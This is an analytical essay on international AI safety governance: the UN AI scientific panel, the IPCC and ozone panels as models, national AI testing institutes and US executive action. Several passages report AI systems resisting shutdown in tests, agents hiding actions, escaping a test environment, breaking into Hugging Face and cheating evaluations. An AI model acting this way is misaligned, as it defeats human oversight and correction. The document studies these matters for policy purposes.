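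His point about tone was reasonable in 2024, when the evidence for some of the gravest risks was largely theoretical, though the interim report did acknowledge that researchers disputed how likely those risks were. The 2026 report goes further and separates risks with strong real-world evidence, such as harm from AI-generated media, from those that rest on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. The criticism has also weakened because models have since begun to do some of the things that once seemed speculative.

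Seoighe's request for broader coverage is harder to satisfy. Human rights assessments could prevent harm unrelated to catastrophe. But if thirty nominees each made one equally sensible request, a report that accepted them all would have little room for its original subject. Printing the objection was a good compromise, because it showed readers what Seoighe thought was missing and left the chair in control of the scope.

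### A record is not a response

The most serious criticism of the report is that it has had little effect on decisions. Its defenders can fairly reply that it was never meant to decide policy. Experts writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that managing AI risks would require international coordination, and that a shared scientific understanding was an important first step. They also thought the British-led report had accomplished a great deal in a short time. On this view, it is unfair to blame the scientists because ministers have not followed the report with international coordination.

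Bengio and colleagues also explain that the second step is difficult because governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may already have happened. A report can better inform this choice but cannot force a government to make it.

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report recorded that several developers had been unable to rule out that their new models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The developers released the models with extra safeguards. This was almost exactly the situation for which ministers in Seoul had planned thresholds, but without those thresholds the finding did not oblige any government to act.

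The report has therefore protected expertise and some attention, but not obligations. An institution that adopts only a report like this should expect the same result. Such a report might even make inaction more comfortable, since a host can welcome a new edition, write a foreword and feel that it has dealt with safety.

The remedy is to oblige governments to respond to the report while keeping its writers independent. A parliament could require its government to reply to each edition in writing within 90 days, stating what it will do about each severe risk for which the evidence has grown, or why it will do nothing. The scientists would still recommend no policy, and the government could still decide to wait. But it would have to put its reasons on record, and the next edition would show whether later evidence supported them.

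## A standing UN panel and the climate panel as its model

Nobody has promised a third edition of the International AI Safety Report. A standing panel avoids that problem because its mandate requires members to keep reporting until somebody changes it. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as a standing panel in August 2025. People usually compare it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988, but the negotiators copied only part of the IPCC's design.

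### How the climate panel works

Almost every government belongs to the IPCC. The panel reviews published studies rather than doing its own research. Its three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its effects and how people can adapt, and ways to reduce emissions.

A full round of reports, called an assessment cycle, takes six to seven years, as Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments first agree on an outline. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. For the sixth cycle, which ended in 2023, the bureau chose 721 authors from 2,858 nominees. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. For the sixth cycle's report on physical science, the authors had to deal with more than 78,000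 comments.

Government delegates then meet to approve each report's summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can reject a change that would contradict their evidence. Governments accept the much longer full report as a whole, without rewriting it.

This procedure gives the summary unusual authority, because ministers cannot easily dismiss sentences that their own government's delegates accepted. It has probably also helped the IPCC last for nearly four decades, since governments have a say in what it studies and a reason to keep sending people.

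The climate panel's process is slow, and government approval weakens its summaries. On the same schedule, an AI assessment begun at the Bletchley summit would end in 2029 or 2030, long after the models it covered had gone out of use. Delegates also remove material that embarrasses them. In 2014 they deleted almost three quarters of a summary passage on international cooperation, according to Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the underlying chapter. The full chapter kept the material, but few ministers read the chapters. Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

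Endorsement also binds governments less than it seems to. Line-by-line approval makes the science more awkward to ignore, but a determined government can still ignore it. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave the IPCC.

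### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol offers a narrower model. In this 1987 treaty, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and to review the limits at least every four years based on expert assessments. Separate panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and technology and economics. The technology panel includes engineers from industry who know, for instance, whether a refrigerator factory could switch to another coolant.

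Governments do not negotiate the wording of these assessments, only how to respond to them. If they cannot reach consensus, the treaty lets a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers. The change binds every party without the delay of a new round of ratification.

The original treaty would have halved the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 1999. In 1990, after the first assessments, governments decided to end the use of these chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries to 1996. Cheaper substitutes and new evidence about the ozone hole also contributed, so the panels deserve only part of the credit. But the experts knew their work was for a particular decision that governments had to make at a known time.

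A treaty also keeps the experts on their subject. A panel that drifted from ozone to urban smog would draw complaints, because governments would lack the evidence they needed for the next review. No comparable AI treaty exists. If governments had adopted the thresholds they discussed in Seoul, a technical panel could report every six months on which models had crossed them. Even then, the work would be harder than for ozone, because scientists can measure chlorine in the atmosphere more reliably than a model's ability to deceive its testers.

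### What resolution 79/325 asks for

Governments gave the AI panel a broad subject and no treaty to serve. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, sets out its rules. Forty members serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they must summarize existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in a report and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the members can describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond.

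The members may also publish thematic briefs, shorter papers on single subjects, when they think it necessary. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel may not cover military AI.

The word "risks" appears once in the resolution, between "opportunities" and "impacts". The text does not mention catastrophe, frontier models or loss of control, so the panel's members could leave all three out of a report without breaking a rule.

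Earlier versions would have directed the panel more firmly towards future dangers. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) collected ideas from consultations with governments. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reprinted the March draft with comments, and CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes the May version.

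| Text, 2025 | Subject of the assessments | Who would choose the experts | Length of term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | Opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks, with early warnings | A selection committee would oversee open nominations | Not specified |
| March | Opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts | Secretary-General for 20 experts, General Assembly for 40 advisers | Three years, renewable once, but two for the first 20 experts |
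| May | Opportunities, risks and impacts | A committee of 20, half of them nominated by governments | Three years |
| August (final) | Opportunities, risks and impacts | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Three years, with no staggering |

The drafts no longer mentioned early warnings by March, or capabilities by May. Both matter for catastrophic risk because most of the danger lies in what the next models will be able to do, and a panel that summarises existing research will usually be describing older models. The ICC had asked governments to make clear that the panel would summarise existing knowledge and conduct no new research. The final text sets a similar limit, but the ICC's request may not be the reason.

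Governments also gave up most of their control over the panel. Under the May draft, a new "Plenary on AI" would have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input. The UN's next revision dropped the plenary and left only one discussion a year in the General Assembly. A later change allowed up to two. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, writes that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more influence on nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

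The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offered a compromise in which an advisory council would aim for consensus on the annual report but could approve it, or change its wording, by a two-thirds vote. Unlike in the IPCC, a single government could not have blocked a sentence. But if the council had mirrored the UN's membership, the bloc of 134 would have held 69% of the votes, enough to rewrite a section on loss of control without anyone else's support. For catastrophic risk, the negotiators were probably right to leave governments out of the drafting.

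The military exclusion widened over the summer. The third revision of the draft resolution (UN, 2025) excluded the use of AI for military purposes from the resolution's scope. The fourth revision extended this exclusion to the panel's activities, and that wording remained in the final text.

### The appointment vote

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, so the United States did not oppose it at the time. The UN then received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, and the Secretary-General proposed 40 names.

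When the list came before the General Assembly in February 2026, the American representative demanded a recorded vote. According to the UN's account of the meeting, 117 members voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 members recorded no vote. The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.

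Ukraine objected to one person on the list, the expert nominated by Russia. Its representative said the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Other governments supported the list but made different requests of the panel. China urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The United Kingdom asked the members to agree on rules for writing reports and handling disagreements, and to publish them.

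The American vote did not stop the panel or deprive it of American expertise. Two computer scientists from the United States, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are members, and their government cannot recall them because they serve in a personal capacity. The panel may instead lose access to information, since it cannot compel companies to disclose anything and most of the companies with relevant information are American.

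### The preliminary report as a test

The members met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and published a report on 1 July. Four months is very fast by the IPCC's standards. The UN's page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* lists seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
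- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

None of them is about catastrophic risk. In its full report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) listed loss of control with bias and flattery by chatbots as "alignment" risks, in the domain of security, systems and the environment. Alignment means that an AI system's behaviour matches human goals and values. The key point on alignment risks has two sentences, while the one on energy, water, minerals and electronic waste has four. Another key point in the same domain describes keeping AI agents controllable as an unsolved problem.

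In the executive summary, however, the members warn that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They write that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that in laboratory tests AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. In a later chapter on AI agents, they list loss of control first among nine issues and conclude that current oversight cannot adequately manage it.

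The members also brought back much of what governments had cut from the mandate. One domain of the report covers capabilities and where they are heading, and the FAQ describes the panel as an "early-warning system", a function dropped from the drafts in March 2025. Bengio said at the launch that science could not guarantee more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua.

Counting headings would therefore understate the report's attention to catastrophic risk. The subject fills less than one of the seven domains, but ministers are much more likely to read the executive summary than the fourth domain. The placement still matters for the experts' work. If the panel organised its working groups by domain, specialists in loss of control would share a group with specialists in water use, and both would have few colleagues who could check their drafts.

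The report gives less weight to biological and chemical weapons. The panel's members list the use of these weapons by non-state actors among the subjects on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions. They write that studies show AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the danger and the conditions for a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood. This is a fair description of the uncertain evidence. The report discusses the technical side of cyberattacks in far more detail, with a two-page case study on Anthropic's Mythos model.

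The panel's members interpret its military exclusion to cover autonomous weapons, as well as chemical and biological misuse in the military domain. They could examine whether a chatbot would help a terrorist grow a pathogen, but not whether it would help an army laboratory do the same. It is unclear whether the exclusion would cover a government-backed militia. The model's dangerous knowledge is the same in each case, so the boundary makes more sense diplomatically than scientifically. Any institution that relies on the panel for evidence needs another source on state weapons programmes.

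### The briefs since July

The report's list of planned briefs looked like a bad sign because it did not include loss of control or weapons, though the members said the list was not complete. They named the environment, child safety, and governance instruments and their effectiveness, and mentioned possible papers on AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets.

Three weeks later, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The panel made the intrusion the subject of its first thematic brief, published on 21 September. Ministers had two days to read the brief before the Security Council met to discuss frontier AI.

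The brief from the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition includes cases less severe than a lasting loss of control, so not every example is a catastrophe. The panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked at the time of the incident. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It distinguished what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and did not predict a severe loss of control.

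The brief is the best evidence that the panel's design can work for catastrophic risk. A committee of governments would have struggled to agree within two months on a text about an American company. The resolution lets the panel's members choose the subjects of their briefs without anyone's permission. However, Oweke points out that these faster briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one in an unedited version.

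A later brief covered capacity-building, a subject that many governments prefer and that China had asked the panel to put first. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, an entry dated 20 November in the UN Innovation Network's online library, describes a paper on how countries can build the skills, data and institutions to benefit from AI. The paper is mainly about development, but it has some bearing on misuse, since the members found that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data.

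The July list was a poor guide to the subjects the members chose, since it included neither loss of control nor capacity-building. The members choose subjects based on events and their own interests. A major incident gave them a reason to write about loss of control in 2026, but they might not do so in a quiet year, when governments are most likely to forget the subject.

### Doubts about independence

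A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown how it would stay independent of companies and governments (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The researchers noted that the panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed the amounts or conditions, and had published no declarations of its members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of improper influence.

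The concern about companies has some basis. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term, but it does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC keeps its disclosures confidential too, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to have such a committee, with rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

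Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could filter the UN panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries. The panel's report states that the members had full discretion over its content, and the panel's FAQ adds that the findings need no UN review or approval. Neither statement rules out informal influence on the members. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN's technology office to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on several agencies. The head of that office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies, though the FAQ describes their role as support only.

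Tucker and colleagues also asked why the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk but covers the inequalities caused by existing systems in less depth. They suspected that this emphasis reflected the research interests of some prominent members. The complaint is hard to accept as a description of the whole report. Human rights and child safety appear in the titles of two domains, and the report has separate chapters on languages, unequal access and disinformation. The executive summary also covers mental health, sexual abuse material and job losses before or alongside the catastrophic dangers.

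Their point about method is stronger. The members did not explain how they selected and ranked their subjects, so readers who care about discrimination cannot tell whether its place in the report reflects the evidence or who sat on the panel. Readers who care about catastrophe should be equally uneasy, because future members could remove loss of control from the executive summary with as little explanation as the current members gave for including it. A published method, such as scoring each risk by severity, likelihood and strength of evidence, would make such a change visible.

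The critics also wanted the report to state disagreements openly. The report describes a "broad consensus" and says no member has to endorse every point. The panel includes both Bengio and Balaraman Ravindran, who disagree sharply about existential risk. Governments would learn more from a short explanation of why such members disagree than from a sentence both can accept.

### When the members change

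So far the panel has given catastrophic risk more attention than its mandate required. Its members chose to include a warning about catastrophe in their first report, though the rules did not require one. Many of the governments that appointed them wanted a report about skills, health and access, and the members could have written only about those.

All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029. The resolution does not specify whether members can serve again, so the whole panel could change on a single day. The March draft would have staggered later appointments by having the first 20 experts serve for two years. If a third of the current seats were filled each year, at least 26 members would remain after any round of appointments, and they could defend work that newcomers did not yet value.

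António Guterres, who proposed the first list of candidates for the panel, leaves office at the end of 2026, and his successor will probably draw up the next one. A Secretary-General who wanted the panel to focus on AI for development could propose 40 excellent candidates without breaking the rules on expertise, geography or gender.

The General Assembly may reconsider the terms of reference even sooner, at the review of the Global Digital Compact planned for 2027. The panel's budget is also insecure, because the resolution directs the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions. A few donors could therefore weaken the work without a vote.

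Governments that want to keep catastrophic risk on the agenda should use the review to add a sentence to the panel's mandate requiring each annual report to assess mass-casualty misuse and loss of control. The sentence should also require each report to explain what has changed since the previous one. Developing countries could reasonably ask for a guaranteed chapter on capacity-building in return. Both topics would then be covered regardless of who sat on the panel. But reopening the resolution could leave the panel with a narrower mandate than it has now, especially with the United States opposed to the whole body.

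The members could create a permanent working group on catastrophic risk without waiting for governments, since the resolution allows them to set up working groups and they have to write most of their own procedures. They could do this before the next annual report, which is due for the second Dialogue in May 2027, and commit the group to publishing a brief every year even if no incident has occurred. The panel of 2029 could still abolish the group, but it would have to do so openly.

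## Government testing institutes and their network

A government testing institute can examine a new model directly, sometimes before its release, unlike a panel that reviews published research. The UK launched the first one at Bletchley, and the Biden administration created an American one under an executive order signed the same week. Their staff test models, look for better ways to test them and advise ministers on what they find. Most cannot order a developer to do anything, unlike the EU's AI Office, which also enforces the law.

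Suppose a developer plans to release a model in a month and gives an institute early access. Biologists ask the model for help with the hard steps in growing a pathogen and judge whether its answers would be useful to a novice. Security specialists put the model in a simulated company network and record how far it gets on its own. Other testers try to trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The developer can then fix any faults before release. The institute may test the model again after release, since users often discover tricks that the testers missed.

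Test results depend on how much effort the testers put in. If a model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts, a single attempt will probably miss the ability, while ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of revealing it. Two competent institutes could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, so they have good reason to agree on methods.

A permanent technical staff could plausibly outlast a change in political priorities. Each summit host sets a new programme, but an institute's scientists keep their jobs, test questions, security clearances and contacts at the companies. A new minister would find these hard to replace. Even a government that cares little about AI safety will want someone to consult when a company announces that its model can find flaws in banking software.

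This design is weak because ministers control the institutes' names and remits, and usually their funding. In 2025, governments announced new names for the British institute, the American institute and the international network that links them, without passing legislation.

### Three new names

Peter Kyle, then the British science secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as risks the institute would study. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI.

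Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with a new team and a list of excluded subjects. But the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, so bias was probably never a large part of its work.

The announcement did not mention loss of control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) raised the subject in a letter to the MP who chairs the Commons science committee. Citing Bengio's report, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the government could not ignore them. The letter did not give the institute a specific task on loss of control.

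On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI's evaluations would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American and foreign models, look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The last duty is trade promotion, which a future director could easily use to convert the center to purposes other than testing for risks.

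By October 2026 the administration had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The written remit on NIST's page for the centre is almost word for word that of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The international network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego. The UK coordinates the network, which still has the ten members that founded it in San Francisco a year earlier: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

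### The network's two texts compared

The table shows the founding mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) alongside the announcement of the new name in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

| Subject | November 2024 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | "advance AI safety" and "minimize harm" | "build shared scientific understanding" and recognised methods of measurement |
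| What members study | "risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems" | "the capabilities of advanced AI" |
| Testing | Common best practices, perhaps with "joint testing exercises" | Exchange of knowledge, to help countries "align on best practices" |
| Remedies | "suggest solutions to address those risks" | None |
| Reason for the work | "potential global risks", as well as AI's benefits | Public trust, which is "vital to AI adoption", new jobs and business opportunities |
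| Other countries | Active engagement "at all levels of development" | No plan to involve them |

The word "risk" appears seven times in the first text and never in the second, where "safety" appears only in the network's old name. The most important change is in what members study. Testing how well a model writes computer code and testing whether it could attack a power station both count as measuring capabilities, so an institute can do the first without the second.

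The two texts differ partly because they are different types of document. Ten governments agreed on the founding statement as a statement of purpose, while the British government wrote the second text as a press release, with jobs and growth in mind. The founding statement was also vaguer than its title suggests, since it did not mention weapons or loss of control. The members had therefore dropped a general concern with risk rather than a specific promise to work on catastrophe.

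### Work under the new names

Access to unreleased models is the clearest area of growth. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*, which adds that the institute had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's directives. The agreements cover tests before public release, assessments afterwards and related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

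The number of developers with agreements rose from two to five after the institute dropped "safety" from its name. However, the new agreements came a month after Anthropic disclosed its Mythos model's capabilities, which probably made both the government and the companies keener to sign. All five agreements are voluntary.

Testing for weapons risks also continued. In November 2024 the American institute had set up a taskforce, TRAINS, in which specialists from several agencies test models for nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber risks. The energy department's national laboratories take part, which matters because few AI researchers can judge advice about a pathogen or a nuclear device. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, a page updated in May 2026, reports that the taskforce kept growing under CAISI, with participants from more than ten agencies.

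The centre had a much smaller budget and much weaker leadership. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). If a thorough evaluation cost $500,000, the whole budget would pay for 20, with nothing left for research or advice.

The centre lost three heads in about a year. In April 2026 the administration pushed out Collin Burns after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. His successor, Chris Fall, confirmed his resignation on 20 July after three months, the day before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The centre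 still had no permanent head in November.

In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre was expected to keep testing and to share its results within government. Later that month Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre keep its mission and publish where possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre had warned American businesses about insecure Chinese models through its reports on DeepSeek.

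The pause had at least one exception. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. One exception is thin evidence of a pattern, but a centre allowed to publish on Chinese models and not on American ones would be of little use to anyone worried about the frontier, where American companies lead.

The British institute kept more of its original work. Two months after changing its name, it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether an AI agent could obtain computing power, copy itself onto other machines and stay there. In July 2025, it and its partners launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. Both address loss of control, which the institute's new name and launch announcement had left out. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page still defines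 the mission broadly, as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and includes research on reducing them.

Work on fraud and abuse images is valuable, but adding it may still have reduced the institute's capacity to work on catastrophic risk. If the institute had 100 researchers and moved ten of them to the new work, that capacity would fall by a tenth, even as ministers described its security focus as stronger.

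On 21 July 2026 the UK government announced that it would abolish the science ministry and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported. The Cabinet Office also took charge of AI strategy and of spreading AI through the civil service, according to the government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The institute is now closer to the prime minister, who could act on its warnings, but it shares a department with officials whose job is to promote AI use. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that the wider reorganisation would create uncertainty and "a loss of focus".

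### Joint tests and shared methods

The network's members ran three joint testing exercises in its first year. In the first, before the San Francisco meeting, they tested one of Meta's Llama models for academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in different languages. The second focused on whether safeguards held up in ten languages. In the third, in July 2025, members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The exercises were mainly meant to compare methods, and none dealt with biological weapons or loss of control.

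The British and American institutes went further in late 2024, when they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published results on biology, cybersecurity and software development. The smaller group found it easier to test sensitive subjects, since ten governments would have to trust one another with questions about pathogens.

By 2026 the full network had moved from joint tests to written guidance. Its members met in Seoul and finished their first best-practice document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document explains to outside evaluators how to choose a test, record the results, make scores comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. Following this guidance would help two laboratories discover, for example, that one had given the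 model a single attempt and the other ten.

Individual members also published essays on harder questions. Singapore's institute asked how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and users, instead of the model alone. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding details on weapons, cyberattacks and ways around safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to start with the decision a test is meant to inform.

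The French advice exposes a gap in the network's work. No government in the network has agreed to act if a model crosses a given threshold, so no set decision depends on the results of even an excellent joint evaluation. The members plan to work on agents next, which is sensible after the July intrusion. But they could produce good guidance on agents for years without examining one that was trying to avoid being shut down.

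### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a new process for frontier models and gave other agencies the lead. The order reduced the centre's influence without closing it or cutting its budget.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring a model's cyber capabilities and to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval.

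NIST, the centre's parent, appears in the order only as one of the bodies that the three agencies must consult on the design. The NSA director decides which models count as covered and is not required to consult NIST. Tanner and colleagues thought it unclear whether the new access would feed into CAISI's evaluations or run parallel to them. Gizmodo, summarising the Journal's unnamed sources, reported that some officials believed the order assigned a new group to work that CAISI was already doing.

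The case for the NSA is reasonable. Its staff know more about hacking than almost anyone, and a public report on how a model broke into a system could help the next attacker. Budd, who wanted CAISI to keep publishing, also called the NSA's expertise critical. But the process measures only cyber capabilities, so a model could give dangerous help with a pathogen, or resist correction, without meeting the definition of a covered frontier model.

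The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps. Developers can decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. The research service sees the order as continuing a shift from safety, meaning making AI systems follow human values, to security against external threats such as cyberattacks. But it notes that CAISI's earlier agreements did not require public results either.

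The agencies roughly met their deadline. On 3 August, a White House official said that the voluntary tests were final and would measure hacking ability (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not explain the metrics or how the government would report results. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

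The centre did get a role in the framework, but the White House then took more direct control of its staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross was one of the officials who had told the centre to stop publishing. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some observers told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the move could bring the centre prominence and money. Others feared that officials would soften its findings to suit the industry.

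An evaluator who tracked only the centre's name, budget and number of agreements would have missed this bypass. It is better to ask who decides whether a model is dangerous, and whether that person has to read the centre's results.

### Whether dropping "safety" helped

Renaming the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation probably helped it survive. Trump revoked the order behind the institute on his first day in office, and Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". Under its old name, the institute would have been easy to abolish. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the change as continuing the "core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. That support might have saved the institute even without the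 new name.

The neutral name may also have kept the United States in the network. It remained a member in 2026, even though it had withdrawn its support from Bengio's report and rejected global governance of AI. A government with that position can more easily send staff to a meeting on measurement.

But the American remit did narrow. Its focus on "demonstrable" risks favours dangers that testers can already show, whereas researchers study loss of control to find it before anyone can demonstrate it in the world. Because the remit introduces its list of risks with "such as", the centre can still add loss of control, and its research blog has covered agents that cheat in evaluations. Yet in November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment, the remit that NIST displayed still named only cyber, biological and chemical risks.

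In Britain the narrowing was mostly good for work on catastrophic risk, because it removed subjects that would have competed for staff. People who worry about bias have more reason to object. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the turn towards defence in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) and warned that frontier models used for national security have dangerous flaws. An institute with close military partners may find it awkward to give the same warning.

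The American centre suffered its worst losses a year after "safety" was dropped from its name, and the new name did not prevent them. It lost its directors, its freedom to publish and its claim to lead on frontier models. A legislature could protect each of these more directly than a name can by giving the director a five-year term, listing loss of control beside biological, chemical and cyber risks in the remit, and requiring a public summary of every evaluation within 60 days, with the dangerous details in a classified annex. It should also require whoever decides which models are covered to respond in writing to the institute's findings.

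## Commitments addressed only to frontier developers

The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul each promised to decide in advance how much risk was too much, and to hold back any model they could not keep below that level. Governments, by contrast, have not agreed to act on what their testing institutes find.

### What the companies promised

The companies agreed on three outcomes. They would manage severe risks effectively, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and be open with governments and other outsiders about how they did it. The full text, which appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), divides these outcomes into eight commitments:

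1. Assess the risks of each frontier model before release and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and monitor how close each model comes to them.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy.
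4. Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold.
5. Keep improving the methods for assessing and reducing risks.
6. Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to do all this.
7. Report publicly on progress, except where that would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.
8. Explain what part outsiders play, if any, in checking the company's risk assessments and its compliance.

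The commitment on reaching a threshold includes the strongest promise, that the company will not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

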